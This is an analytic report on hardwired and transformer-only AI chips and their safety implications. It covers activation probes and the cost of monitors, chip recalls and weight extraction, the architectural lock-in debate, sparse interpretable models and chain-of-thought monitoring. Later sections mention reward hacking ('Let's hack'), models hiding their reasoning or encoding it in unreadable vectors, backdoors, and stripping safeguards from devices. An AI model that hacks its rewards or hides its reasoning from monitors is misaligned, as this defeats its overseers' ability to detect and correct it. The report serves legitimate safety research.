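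The final version also reads the internal state of the model it protects. It flagged 0.05% of real traffic, and in more than 1,700 hours of attacks nobody found a single method that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions. A filter this good would probably be the best immediate protection against the hypothetical fault in data centres. Whether a hardwired chip could support the final version depends on what information the chip exposes.

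### Reading the model's activations

Activations are the numbers that pass from one layer of a model to the next while it works. They can reveal that a model is dealing with a dangerous subject even when the text is in code. The simplest detector is a linear probe. It multiplies each activation *a*<sub>i</sub> by a learned weight *w*<sub>i</sub>, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

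*p* = *σ*(*w*<sub>1</sub>*a*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*a*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>*a*<sub>n</sub> + *b*),

where *σ* is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and *b* is a constant. Cunningham and colleagues average the totals over several neighbouring tokens during training, so that one odd token doesn't condemn a whole answer. A probe costs almost nothing because the protected model has already calculated the activations. With probes, the complete filter cost an eighth as much as the two-stage version without them.

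For a probe to work, the chip must either send out the activations of at least one layer for every token or run the probe itself and send out the result. One layer of Llama 3.1 8B produces 4,096 activations per token, or about 8 kilobytes at two bytes each. At 17,000 tokens a second, that is roughly 140 megabytes a second, well within the 4,000 megabytes a second carried by the slowest PCI Express link that Li considers for the Immutable Tensor Architecture. But designers have to provide the connection before manufacture, because a developer who discovers a fault later can't add it.

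Neither Bajic's launch article nor The Next Platform's account of the HC1 mentions access to activations, but hardwiring doesn't rule it out. In Li's design, the chip has to send intermediate results from every layer to the laptop's processor, where monitoring software could read them. When a large model is split across cards, the cards also have to pass activations to one another, so the host computer could presumably copy them on the way.

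Some repairs need to change activations as well as read them. *LoRA-Patch*, for example, counteracts backdoors by adding stored corrections to the activations as the model generates its answer. Adding them is easy in software but would need dedicated circuits in a hardwired chip.

Without such access, researchers who study the inner workings of models could still examine a software copy on GPUs if its rounded weights were exactly the same as the chip's. They could re-run recorded conversations on the copy and read its activations, but they could not monitor the model live or study unrecorded conversations on private devices. If the model were proprietary, outside researchers would also depend on the developer for the copy.

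### Keeping pace with the chip

If neither a filter nor a probe is enough, the operator can have a larger language model monitor the conversations and alert a person. The speed of hardwired chips makes this difficult. *AI baked into silicon*, a blog post on Taalas, gives a fast human reading speed as about five tokens a second. At that rate, a person would need almost an hour to read what the HC1 generates in one second.

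Another model can read much faster than a person because it processes many tokens at once. A monitor with 8 billion weights performs about 16 billion operations for each token it reads. To keep up with one HC1 running at full speed, it would need 272 trillion operations a second, more than a quarter of an H100's theoretical maximum. Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage arrangement would reduce this by more than half.

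Running a monitor on GPUs could still cancel out much of the saving from hardwiring. Suppose the monitor adds 23.7% to the cost of running a model on GPUs, as Anthropic's first filters did. If a hardwired chip then cuts the model's cost to a twentieth, as Taalas claims, and the monitor stays on GPUs, the monitor would cost nearly five times as much as the model it watches. An operator might be tempted to check only a sample of conversations to reduce costs.

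Delay is less of a problem in a chat service, where the operator can hold back each answer until the monitor has checked it. The HC1 can finish a long answer in under a tenth of a second, so the user would still get a quick reply if the check took half a second. An AI agent that performs hundreds of steps in a row would be delayed by the check at every step. The operator could instead hold back only steps with outside effects, such as sending an email or running a program.

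The same technology could make monitoring much cheaper. At Taalas's claimed costs, an HC1 with a second hardwired chip to monitor it would cost a tenth as much as an unmonitored model on GPUs, and one with three monitors would cost a fifth as much. But a hardwired monitor would be as hard to correct as any other hardwired model, and an attacker who obtained the same chip could practise against it without anyone noticing. It would be safer to combine it with a small filter on GPUs that the operator could update whenever a new attack appeared.

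### Withdrawing the chips

A data centre operator can switch its chips off the same day, though it would need enough spare GPUs to keep the service running. Replacing the chips would take longer. Even if new ones arrived within Taalas's two months, the operator would still have to install 50,000 cards. Until then, without spare GPUs, it would have to either suspend the service or rely on adapters and filters.

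The 50,000 chips in customers' devices are a bigger problem, because the developer would have to find the owners and persuade them to return products that still appeared to work. The cost of the chips might be the smaller obstacle. Li estimates $190 for a device with a hardwired 7-billion-weight model at a volume of 100,000, so replacing all 100,000 would cost about $19 million, or about $35 million with less optimistic assumptions about wiring. AMD would now presumably have to organise a recall of Taalas's chips.

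### Hardwired chips and open weights

Once customers own them, hardwired chips are as hard to withdraw as open weights, which anyone can download. *AI baked into silicon* argues that hardwired chips in private hands share many of the security problems of open weights, since the manufacturer can't see how people use the model, revoke access or replace it. A company that keeps the chips in its own data centre and sells only access can still log conversations and block users, just as it can with GPUs.

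| | Developer's own GPUs | Open weights | Hardwired chip in a customer's hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer can correct every copy | Yes | No | No |
| Developer can log use and cut off access | Yes | No | No |
| User can retrain the main weights | No | Yes | No |
| User can load an adapter | Only if the developer allows it | Yes | If the chip accepts it |
| User can copy the model | No | Yes | Not without extracting the weights |

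The ban on copying matters most. An open model can be on millions of computers within days of a download, whereas a model hardwired into 100,000 chips stays on those chips. A government could count them, as it counts other hardware, but the count would understate what they can do because each chip is so fast. The main concern in the blog post is that someone could buy a few thousand cheap devices, remove their safeguards and use them as a portable data centre for disinformation.

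Fixed main weights offer less protection if the chip's owner can change the adapters. The post assumes that an attacker would have to hack the adapter memory to remove a model's safeguards, and that this would be harder than retraining an open model. But Taalas offers adapters as a feature of the HC1, so an owner with full control of the card might not need to hack anything. The figures in *HyperSafe* suggest that even a customer with no bad intentions could weaken the safeguards. A chip that accepted only approved adapters would be safer in this respect, but its owner would depend on the manufacturer for every repair.

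Someone could also try to recover the weights from the chip and save them as an ordinary file. A specialist laboratory would remove the chip's layers one at a time, photograph them with an electron microscope and reconstruct the circuit. Li estimates that this would take three to six months for a 28-nanometre chip and cost over $50,000, compared with about $2,000 for copying weights from a conventional system. The $50,000 figure looks low, because Li puts the rent for a suitable laboratory at $5,000 to $10,000 a day, and three months at the lower rate would cost about $450,000. Li also warns that an attacker might infer the weights from the chip's power consumption, which follows a regular pattern because the weights never change. Recovering billions of weights this way would require new techniques.

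Extracting the model from an HC1 hardly matters because Llama 3.1 8B is already public. But a competitor or government could easily justify spending even $2 million to extract a secret model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and after one success the model could be copied without limit. Developers of the most valuable models therefore have a strong reason to keep hardwired chips in their own buildings, where they can also monitor and replace them.

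### Testing before manufacture

*AI baked into silicon* concludes that developers should test a model thoroughly before they build it into millions of chips, though it concedes that current tests are far from comprehensive. Developers can start before the hardware is ready by running the exact rounded weights on GPUs. But every month of testing shortens the chip's useful life, so developers will be under pressure to test quickly.

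In return, test results stay valid for longer, because the main weights of a hardwired model remain the ones that the testers examined. A company that serves a model from GPUs can change it at any time, and users and outside testers may not notice. A hospital that had spent a year evaluating a hardwired diagnostic model could rely on it not changing overnight, and researchers could keep looking for faults in the same model for years. This holds only if the adapter, any hidden instructions and the filters also stay the same, so the operator would need to record those and repeat the tests whenever they changed.

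Stability is most useful where the task changes slowly and the operator can still reach the chips. It is least useful in cheap devices that nobody can update, because attackers also have years to study the same model and any attack they find will work on every copy. For these products in particular, a developer could keep testing while the factory makes the chips and hold the finished stock until testing ends. If it found a fault then, it would lose the chips but avoid a recall.

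## Etched's Sohu: do specialised chips slow changes in AI architecture?

A transformer-only chip could make the transformer itself hard to replace, though it avoids the problem with a hardwired chip, which makes a single model hard to correct. Etched, of San Jose, California, announced its transformer-only chip, Sohu, in June 2024. Sohu's history is the closest thing so far to a test of whether specialised chips slow changes in AI architecture.

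### A chip for transformers only

A transformer alternates between attention, which compares each token with earlier ones to work out which matter, and steps that multiply the results by large tables of weights. Etched planned to build this sequence into Sohu's circuits and load the weights from HBM. In its announcement, *Etched is Making the Biggest Bet in AI*, Etched said the chip would run all the leading language models of the day, as well as Stable Diffusion 3, an image generator built on a transformer. It would not run Stable Diffusion 2, the protein-folding model AlphaFold 2, or the recommendation models behind advertisements on Instagram. The company wrote that its chips would be "useless" if another architecture replaced the transformer.

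Etched argued that GPUs sacrifice a lot of computing power to be flexible. An H100 has about 270,000 circuits that multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. At roughly 10,000 transistors each, they account for 2.7 billion of the chip's 80 billion transistors, or a little over 3%. This figure makes GPUs look more wasteful than they are, because the other transistors include caches, registers and memory connections, which a transformer-only chip also needs. Etched also expected Sohu to use more than 90% of its arithmetic capacity, compared with about 30% for a GPU.

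Extra arithmetic capacity is useful only when memory isn't the bottleneck. Etched argued that batching removes this bottleneck when prompts are long. In its example, a chip running Llama 70B processes a prompt of 2,048 tokens from one user and, in the same pass, one new token for each of 127 others. The pass takes about 304 trillion operations and reads 212 gigabytes, made up of 140 gigabytes of weights and 72 of conversation caches. That is about 1,400 operations per byte, compared with about one when a chip generates text for a single user. An H200 would reach its arithmetic limit long before its bandwidth limit. The advantage shrinks when a model turns a short question into thousands of tokens of reasoning, because the chip then spends most of its time generating text rather than reading prompts.

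Etched's main claim was that a server with eight Sohu chips would process over 500,000 tokens a second with Llama 70B and replace 160 H100s. The benchmark used prompts of 2,048 tokens and answers of 128, and the total must include the prompt tokens. If 160 H100s match the server, each handles about 3,125 tokens a second. If those were all output tokens, each H100 would also have to process 16 input tokens for every output token, or about 53,000 tokens a second in total. At 140 billion operations per token, that would be nearly four times the chip's peak speed. With prompts counted in the total, the Sohu server would generate only about 29,000 output tokens a second. The comparison with the H100 could still be fair, since Etched presumably counted tokens the same way for both.

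A bigger weakness is that Etched had no chip to measure in 2024, so the Sohu figures were projections. Its first silicon came back from the factory in early 2026. Etched also labelled the announcement's figures for Nvidia's next generation as estimates. Commenters in a forum discussion, *New fast transformer inference ASIC Sohu by Etched*, noted that a throughput figure for a server with unspecified characteristics did not show how quickly each user would get an answer or at what cost.

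### The product that shipped

On 30 June 2026, Etched (2026) announced a working chip, $800 million in funding and over $1 billion in customer contracts. The announcement doesn't mention Sohu. It lists DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama and Mamba as already running on the company's systems. Mamba is a state-space model rather than a transformer, so it keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of looking back over every earlier token. Two years earlier, Etched had named state-space models among the architectures that could make its chips useless.

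*Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company switched from chips for specific models to inference accelerators for a variety of architectures. Radical Ventures, an investor, still calls the design "transformer-native" on its *Etched* page, so the chip may run transformers best, but it can load other architectures. Sohu as Etched first described it apparently never reached a customer.

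Little is known about how well the new system performs. Etched's *Frontier Inference Clusters* (2026) describes arithmetic circuits that run at under half the voltage of most AI chips, which reduces heat and lets designers fit more of them. It also describes a fast network through which the chips share memory. Etched says the system sustains over 80% of its peak speed on very large models, but published no comparison with a GPU. eWeek's *Etched's AI Chip Contracts Top $1B Ahead of First Shipments* notes that Etched had also released no third-party benchmarks.

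The trading firm Jane Street installed the first customer rack in July. In August, Etched's *From Zero to One* (2026) quoted the firm as "pleased with the early results" but gave no figures. Jane Street also led the $700 million funding round that Etched announced the same day, so it is not a neutral judge. Nobody outside the company and its backers has shown how much cheaper the system makes inference, the figure that matters most for lock-in.

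### The hardware lottery

The fear that chips can hold back ideas is older than Sohu. Hooker (2020) introduced the term *hardware lottery* for cases in which an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. A good idea can look like a failure for decades if no existing machine suits it.

Neural networks are her main example. By the end of the 1980s, researchers had the essential methods, including backpropagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to an error, and convolutional networks, which search for the same pattern in every part of an image. Computers of the time relied on central processing units (CPUs), which are good at long sequences of varied instructions. A neural network mostly repeats one operation, multiplication, millions of times, and a CPU can do only a few multiplications at once.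 Networks large enough to produce impressive results were too slow to train, and many researchers concluded that the approach itself was poor.

The solution was the GPU, which manufacturers had developed for computer games to calculate the colours of many pixels in parallel. In the 2000s, programmers began to use GPUs for other work. Hooker compares two experiments to show how much this mattered. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team reported doing the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

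Progress was also held back by a lack of large collections of labelled images, which became available only around that time, so GPUs in 1990 would not have brought the whole breakthrough forward by two decades. Still, the example shows that a mismatch with hardware can discourage researchers from pursuing an idea that later proves extremely valuable.

Hooker suspected that GPUs were now holding back other ideas, as CPUs had held back neural networks. Capsule networks, for example, group artificial neurons so that a model can represent the parts of an object and how they fit together. Their unusual operations ran reasonably well on CPUs but badly on GPUs and TPUs. Nobody knows whether capsule networks would have succeeded on better-suited chips, and the same uncertainty applies to every present-day example. Hooker also expected specialisation to hold back new ideas even more, because a new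 chip takes two to three years and tens of millions of dollars to develop.

Etched agreed with the theory and used it as a selling point. In its 2024 announcement, the company called the arrival of chips like Sohu "the point of no return", after which a rival architecture would have to run faster on GPUs than transformers run on Sohu.

Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind argue on the blog of SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, that the lottery now favours any method that programmers can express as matrix multiplication, the operation at which AI chips excel. Algorithms that suit existing chips come to dominate, and manufacturers then build still more specialised chips for them. The two also give the opposing case, that if everyone uses similar hardware, ideas compete on fairly equal terms and each improvement in the hardware helps them all. Deep learning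 may have won because it makes the best use of growing computing power, in which case little was lost when other methods fell behind.

Hooker's later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, shifts attention away from architecture. It argues that making models bigger is bringing smaller returns and that much recent progress came from other techniques, such as distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one, and training on human preferences. Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* gives two of her examples: Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B. Hooker expects future gains from better synthetic data, more computation when models are used, and better interfaces.

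The essay is about scale rather than chips, but it bears on lock-in. Most of these improvements change a model's weights or the way people use it, and a transformer-only chip could benefit from all of them. A hardwired chip would miss any that required full retraining. If Hooker is right about where progress will come from, fixing the architecture in hardware gives up less than it seems to, but fixing the weights still gives up a lot.

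### Which chips tolerate which changes

The table compares five kinds of change with the four degrees of specialisation. The entries for transformer-only chips are based mainly on Etched's 2024 description of Sohu, and those for hardwired chips on how such chips store a model. Several entries are inferences, especially those on new attention methods, because no manufacturer has published a full list of what its chip can't run.

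| Change | GPU | Inference accelerator | Transformer-only chip | Hardwired chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only small changes, by adapter |
| New layer sizes | Yes | Yes, if the model fits in memory | Yes, within the limits of the circuits | No |
| Mixture of experts | Yes | Yes | Only if the designers provided for it | Only if the original model had it |
| New attention methods | Yes, with new software | Usually, but some may run slowly | Only variations close to the original | No |
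| Non-transformer designs | Yes, but some run slowly | Some, as Etched's 2026 system shows | No | No |

A mixture-of-experts model divides some of its layers into many blocks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. This reduces the arithmetic, but a chip needs extra circuits or software to direct the tokens. A manufacturer could hardwire a mixture of experts, or even a design that isn't a transformer, but the owner of the finished chip couldn't switch from one to the other.

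The SIGARCH post proposes treating a chip as too specialised if it can't adapt to new approaches. Sohu would have failed this test by design. Etched's 2026 system passes it for Mamba because it can run that architecture, though not necessarily cheaply.

### What it costs to leave a cheap design

A new architecture that a special chip can't run has to compete from GPUs. Suppose that an old design costs 1 unit to serve on GPUs and 1/*k* on a special chip. The new design needs *g* times as much GPU computation as the old one, so it costs *g*. Compared with the old design on its special chip, it costs

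*g* ÷ (1/*k*) = *g* × *k*

times as much. Now let the new design be a safer one that needs 20% more computation, and let the special chip make the old design ten times cheaper. With *g* = 1.2 and *k* = 10, the safer design costs 12 times as much to serve. Had both designs stayed on GPUs, the difference would have been 20%.

To compete on these terms, the new design must offer *k* times (here, 12 times) as much value per unit of GPU cost as the old one. Few improvements are that large. A safer design is at a further disadvantage because much of its benefit goes to people other than the customer who pays for it.

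The result depends heavily on *k*. In 2024 Etched claimed that Sohu would be about ten times faster and cheaper than Nvidia's next generation of GPUs, and Taalas claims a twentyfold cost advantage for the HC1. With *k* = 2, the safer design would cost 2.4 times as much. The value of *k* also tends to fall while a chip is in development. Etched said in its announcement that GPU speed was growing 2.5-fold every two years. At that rate, a tenfold speed lead in June 2024 would have shrunk to fourfold by the time the company announced a working chip.

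A new design may also be able to use the special chip for part of its work. If the chip can do a fraction *f* and GPUs do the rest, the cost ratio becomes

*g* × (*f* + *k*(1 − *f*)).

With *f* = 0.9, the safer design costs about 2.3 times as much as the old one instead of 12 times, excluding the cost of moving data between chips. A safety feature is therefore more likely to spread if researchers change only one component of the transformer. AMD's plan to put Taalas's technology in the same systems as GPUs could make it easier to divide the work between them.

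Ratios can also exaggerate the problem when inference is cheap. If a million tokens of the old design cost $1 on GPUs, they would cost 10 cents on the special chip, and a million tokens of the safer design would cost $1.20. The extra $1.10 could make a free chatbot too expensive to run, but it would hardly matter to a law firm if those tokens saved an hour of a lawyer's time.

The new design could get its own chip, which Etched promised in 2024 to build if a better architecture appeared. A chip that serves the model at 1/*k* of the GPU cost saves 1 − 1/*k* of the GPU bill, or 90% when *k* = 10. Etched put the cost of a chip project at $50–100 million, so a design that would otherwise cost about $110 million to serve on GPUs could repay even the higher figure. Etched had raised $800 million by the time it announced a working chip, though some of that paid for racks, software and a factory.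 If a chip project cost that much, the GPU bill would have to be close to $900 million for the savings to cover it. A popular commercial model could reach that level, but an experimental safer architecture with no customers could not, and it would struggle to attract customers without its own chip.

### What developers did in 2025 and 2026

Etched's change of course is evidence against strong lock-in. The company had more reason than anyone to keep AI on a fixed architecture, yet it chose to support alternatives. The likely reason is the market that Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Etched* describes, in which models change every few weeks, developers keep reinventing attention, and the balance between dense and sparse models keeps shifting. As an investor, Sequoia has an interest in praising the final product, but this account makes the company's original plan look worse.

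Lu (2026), in *Modernizing Amdahl's Law*, offers a mathematical explanation for this kind of retreat. Lu divides a computing job into a settled part and a part, *S*, that developers keep improving by spending more computation on it. A designer gives a fraction *x* of the hardware to special circuits, which are *R* times as efficient as programmable ones on the settled part. The running time is then

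*T*(*x*) = (1 − *S*)/(1 + (*R* − 1)*x*) + *S*/(1 − *x*).

As *x* grows, the settled part runs faster, but less programmable hardware remains for the changing part. Special circuits are worthwhile only if *R* is greater than 1/(1 − *S*), so they must be more than twice as efficient when half of the work is settled, and more than ten times as efficient when only a tenth is. Even with a twentyfold advantage, the best design in the second case would devote only about 2% of the hardware to them and save less than 1% of the running time.

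Lu's formula assumes that special circuits can't do any of the work that changes, and much of the conclusion follows from that assumption. Lu also doesn't measure *S* for a real AI service. The formula leaves open which parts of a transformer count as settled. If attention changes every few months but large matrix multiplication stays the same, a designer can safely specialise the chip for the multiplication. Lu points out that Google did this with its TPUs, which speed up that general operation rather than any one model.

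In this period, developers adopted several designs that Sohu, as first announced, probably could not have run. In September 2025, 15 months after the announcement, the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-Next. Three of every four layers replace standard attention with a method that keeps a running summary, much as Mamba does. Nvidia has also released models that combine Mamba layers with transformer layers. These hybrids keep some standard attention layers, but a chip that could run only those layers would be of little use for the whole model.

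Developers adopted mixture-of-experts models because they need much less arithmetic, even though they fit the hardware awkwardly in some respects. Batching saves less time when users' tokens go to different experts, because each reading of the weights then serves fewer users. The models also need enough memory for every expert, including idle ones. Chip designers adjusted. For example, Etched used the dense Llama 70B for its benchmark in 2024, but in 2026 it advertised support for mixture-of-experts models with many trillions of parameters.

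In other cases, hardware has shaped an idea without stopping it. Mamba's inventors redesigned it in 2024 so that most of its computation is matrix multiplication, which made it much faster to train on GPUs. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg describe this as a general habit among researchers, who recast problems as a series of matrix multiplications to benefit from existing chips and software. An idea that nobody could recast this way might have disappeared before many people heard of it.

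The Chinese company MiniMax used a faster alternative to standard attention in most layers of its M1 model, released in June 2025, but returned to standard attention for its M2 model that October. Its engineers said that the faster method had done worse on complicated reasoning and that the software for serving it was less mature. Only the software problem fits the hardware lottery, and the weakness in reasoning might have been enough on its own to make the company switch back.

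At least one warning looks too pessimistic. *Beyond Moore's Law* (April 2025) warned that chips optimised for transformers could lead developers to neglect text diffusion, in which a model drafts a whole passage and refines many tokens at once. Google presented an experimental text diffusion model the next month. Many diffusion models also use transformer layers and differ mainly in how they generate text, so they may suit transformer chips better than the warning implies.

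Dubach, in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, makes the stronger claim that developers release whatever fits the hardware. In his example, an architecture that scores twice as well on benchmarks but runs three times worse at inference will not win. That architecture offers only two-thirds as much value per unit of cost, so it would lose even if *k* were 1 and no special chip existed. Inefficient designs are already at a disadvantage on ordinary GPUs, and a special chip increases that disadvantage.

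These cases suggest that specialised chips did not prevent architectural change in 2025 and 2026. They can't show what would have happened if cheap transformer-only chips had been in wide use, because none were. They also can't show whether GPUs had already narrowed the choice of architectures. Etched noted in 2024 that leading models had kept nearly the same architecture for the five years from GPT-2 to Llama 3, when almost all of them ran on flexible chips.

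### Training, market share and faster chip design

Specialised inference chips can slow changes in AI architecture only to a limited extent, because training stays on flexible hardware. Etched designed Sohu for inference alone, so researchers could still have invented, trained and tested new architectures on GPUs. The chips could hinder deployment of new architectures more than research, because a developer about to spend a billion dollars on training will choose an architecture partly by what it will cost to serve.

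Specialised inference chips could also affect training, because training increasingly depends on inference. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from those that score well. If specialised chips made these attempts ten times cheaper for transformers, developers would have another reason to keep training transformers.

If GPUs keep most of the market, as Lisa Su of AMD and TrendForce both expect, specialised chips are also less likely to slow changes in AI architecture, because developers will still be able to run new architectures on GPUs.

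Market share also affects prices. If specialised chips can meet only a small part of the demand, most customers will still pay for inference on GPUs, and the owners of specialised chips can charge nearly the same price and keep the difference. In the earlier example, the safer design would then cost 1.2 times the going rate instead of 12 times. Lock-in becomes severe only when specialised chips are common enough for competition to pull prices down to their costs. This inference from ordinary economics suggests that the supply of such chips is a better warning sign than the speed of any one of them.

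Faster chip design could shorten the period in which a new architecture has to compete while running on GPUs. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) reports that systems built on language models produced publishable ideas for chip mechanisms with 95% success and cut the time needed to evaluate ideas from months to minutes. If design also became cheaper, it could be worth building chips for less popular architectures. At $10 million per project and *k* = 10, a GPU bill of about $11 million would be enough to justify one.

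Ideas and simulations account for only part of the delay, however. A factory still needs months to make the chips, and engineers have to build boards, cooling systems and software around them. Etched's chief executive, Gavin Uberti, told Deutscher that the first rack took three years and the next would be much faster. Etched said in a press release that it is developing three generations of hardware in parallel. Taalas's two-month turnaround applies to new weights, not a new architecture, so it does not show how long this delay would last.

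While any delay lasts, the cost barrier would hold back harmful changes as well as useful ones. A chip that made today's transformers very cheap to run could discourage both designs that are easier to inspect and designs that reason in a form people can't read.

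## Sparse models and reasoning without text: two architecture changes that matter for safety

A cost barrier against new architectures could help or hurt safety, depending on which architectures it holds back. OpenAI has trained transformers in which almost all of the weights are zero. These are much easier to understand than ordinary models but far more expensive to run. Other researchers are developing models that do part of their reasoning in internal numbers instead of words, which could make AI more efficient but harder to supervise.

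### Models with few connections

In an ordinary transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron takes input from many others. Neurons also tend to respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. One suspected reason is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by having concepts share neurons. Tracing how such a model reached an answer requires following a huge number of small contributions.

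Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to prevent this tangle during training. They trained small transformers on Python code, and after each training step they kept only the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense model and reduced the number of weights they kept over roughly the first half of training. The sparsest models ended with about one nonzero weight in 1,000. Mixture-of-experts models, though often called sparse, are dense in this sense because nearly all their weights are nonzero.

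To measure how interpretable the models were, the team wrote 20 tasks in which a model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one task, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must keep track of whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, the team searched for the smallest circuit, or group of neurons and connections, that could do it alone. They froze as many other neurons as possible at their average values, so that these carried no information, while holding the error at a level that corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The fewer connections the circuit needed, the more interpretable they considered the model.

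The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. The sparse models also depended on these circuits, since performance on the task collapsed when the team froze only the circuit.

A small circuit can still be hard to understand, so the team examined three by hand, spending about a day on each. The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. Near the start of the model, one neuron detects a quotation mark and another registers whether it is single or double. Later, an attention component finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. Another circuit decides whether to close one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. The team predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets. This happened, and similar inputs caused the same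 mistake in dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a mistake that nobody had yet seen is better evidence that the team understood the circuit than its small size is.

Later work supports the finding, but scale remains its main limit. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers can be explained individually, unlike the weights of dense models. The OpenAI team found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and even the small model in the HC1 has 8 billion weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review published a year later, describes the same difficulty.

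### Why sparse models are expensive

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Some of the extra computation is due to the training method, which leaves many neurons permanently inactive, and some is due to the hardware.

An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second in the circuits that multiply dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion in all its other circuits. The fast circuits work on large blocks, which the chip copies from memory in one piece. If the nonzero weights are scattered at random, nearly every block consists mostly of zeros, and the chip fetches and multiplies those zeros too. The slower, programmable circuits can skip them. Based on arithmetic speed alone, skipping should be faster once fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero. In practice, the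 team found it was faster only below 1%, presumably because collecting scattered numbers takes extra time.

Nvidia's chips support one regular form of sparsity, in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. This at most doubles the speed, and the team usually gained less. It helps little with a model in which 999 of every 1,000 weights are zero. Training is harder still, because the method has to calculate an update for every weight, including the zeros, before selecting which to keep.

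A chip designed for sparse models would help, but the OpenAI team conclude that sparse models can never be as efficient as dense ones. The chip would need wiring to carry each weight separately from memory to the right arithmetic circuit, and that wiring would take up space that a dense chip uses for arithmetic. Their argument is theoretical, since they didn't design such a chip. A sparse model also wouldn't have to match a dense one to be useful. If a chip reduced the efficiency penalty from a hundredfold to fivefold, some hospitals or governments might accept it for a model they could inspect.

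Chips built for dense transformers would make little difference to this penalty. A sparse transformer is still a transformer, so a transformer-only chip could store the zeros and run the model as if it were dense, if the chip also supported the step that sets small activations to zero. The model would still cost at least 100 times as much to run as a dense one on the same chip. The owner would lose the option of using programmable circuits to skip the zeros, which is the kind of flexibility that Etched planned to remove from Sohu.

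Hardwired chips might suit sparse models better than any other kind. A hardwired chip doesn't move weights, so it avoids the objection to sparse chips, which is that they have to move each weight individually. In the design by Liu and colleagues, the weights exist only as the routes of wires, so a weight of zero would need no wire, and the saved space could hold a larger model. This is an inference from the two designs, and apparently nobody has tested it. Irregular wiring might be difficult to lay out, and the model would still be expensive to train. The HC1 probably reserves a place for every weight, including zeros, so it would save no space.

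Today's specialised inference chips are therefore not the main obstacle to sparse models. A design that costs 100 times as much as a dense model on GPUs, the most flexible chips available, has already lost commercially. If this is a case of the hardware lottery, the decisive step came when GPU makers devoted most of their chips' arithmetic power to dense matrices.

Safety researchers may benefit from sparse models even if nobody deploys them. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with a set of "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A test on a second task had a weaker effect. To save computation,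 the team suggest training such sparse companions only for narrow subjects, such as deception or the refusal of harmful requests. A companion could run on a laboratory's GPUs, whatever chips served the dense model to customers, as long as the researchers had a software copy of the dense model.

### Text as a model's working memory

The second change is to how models reason. Current reasoning models write out intermediate steps, their chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why the transformer architecture makes this necessary on hard problems. The position paper has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

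Within a transformer, information moves only upwards, from each layer to the next. A later token can use the intermediate results of earlier ones, but only in layers above those that produced them. Information from the top layer can return to the bottom only as a token that the model has written. A model with 32 layers can therefore do at most 32 layers of consecutive computation internally, and any longer chain of reasoning has to pass through the text.

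People can read a model's reasoning because the architecture makes the model write as it reasons, and training on human text teaches it to use words mostly in the ordinary way. The architecture alone doesn't guarantee readable text, because a model could in principle use words as a private code.

A second AI model can read this text and flag signs of misbehaviour. Some models have written things like "Let's hack" before exploiting flaws in their training tasks. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring will miss some misbehaviour, because a model may leave its real reasons out of the text and some harmful actions need little reasoning. They still consider it valuable because methods for reading a model's activations are not yet reliable enough to replace it.

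They also warn that the opportunity is fragile, and list new architectures among the threats. They advise developers to consider whether to proceed with an architecture that lacks readable reasoning, and to document the decision publicly if they release the model. They do not recommend committing permanently to today's chains of thought, because this might rule out better safety methods.

### Reasoning in vectors

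Latent reasoning gives information another route from the top of the model to the bottom. Normally, the model uses the vector, or list of numbers, from its top layer, *h*<sub>t</sub>, only to choose the next token. In latent reasoning, as *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) explains, the model skips the choice and uses the vector itself as its next input:

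*e*<sub>t+1</sub> = *h*<sub>t</sub>.

It repeats this for several steps and returns to text only for the answer. Models have to learn to work this way, and *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes two methods. COCONUT replaces a few written steps at a time with vectors during training, while CODI teaches a model to compress its written reasoning into vectors.

A vector can carry far more information than a word. A choice among 128,000 tokens conveys at most 17 bits. The vector Llama 3.1 8B produces holds about 65,000 bits, although much of this is presumably redundant. But the vectors don't inherently translate into words. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) identifies this as the source of both the efficiency and the danger.

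Looped transformers also let a model think for longer without writing. They send the same vector through the same layers several times before choosing a token. Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, write the basic form as

*h*<sub>r+1</sub> = *F*(*h*<sub>r</sub>),

where *F* is the shared group of layers and *r* counts the passes. A group of four layers that runs 32 times provides 128 layers' worth of consecutive work with the weights of only four. The model still writes a token after the last pass, so its chain of thought doesn't disappear. It can simply do more between one word and the next, as an ordinary model with more layers could.

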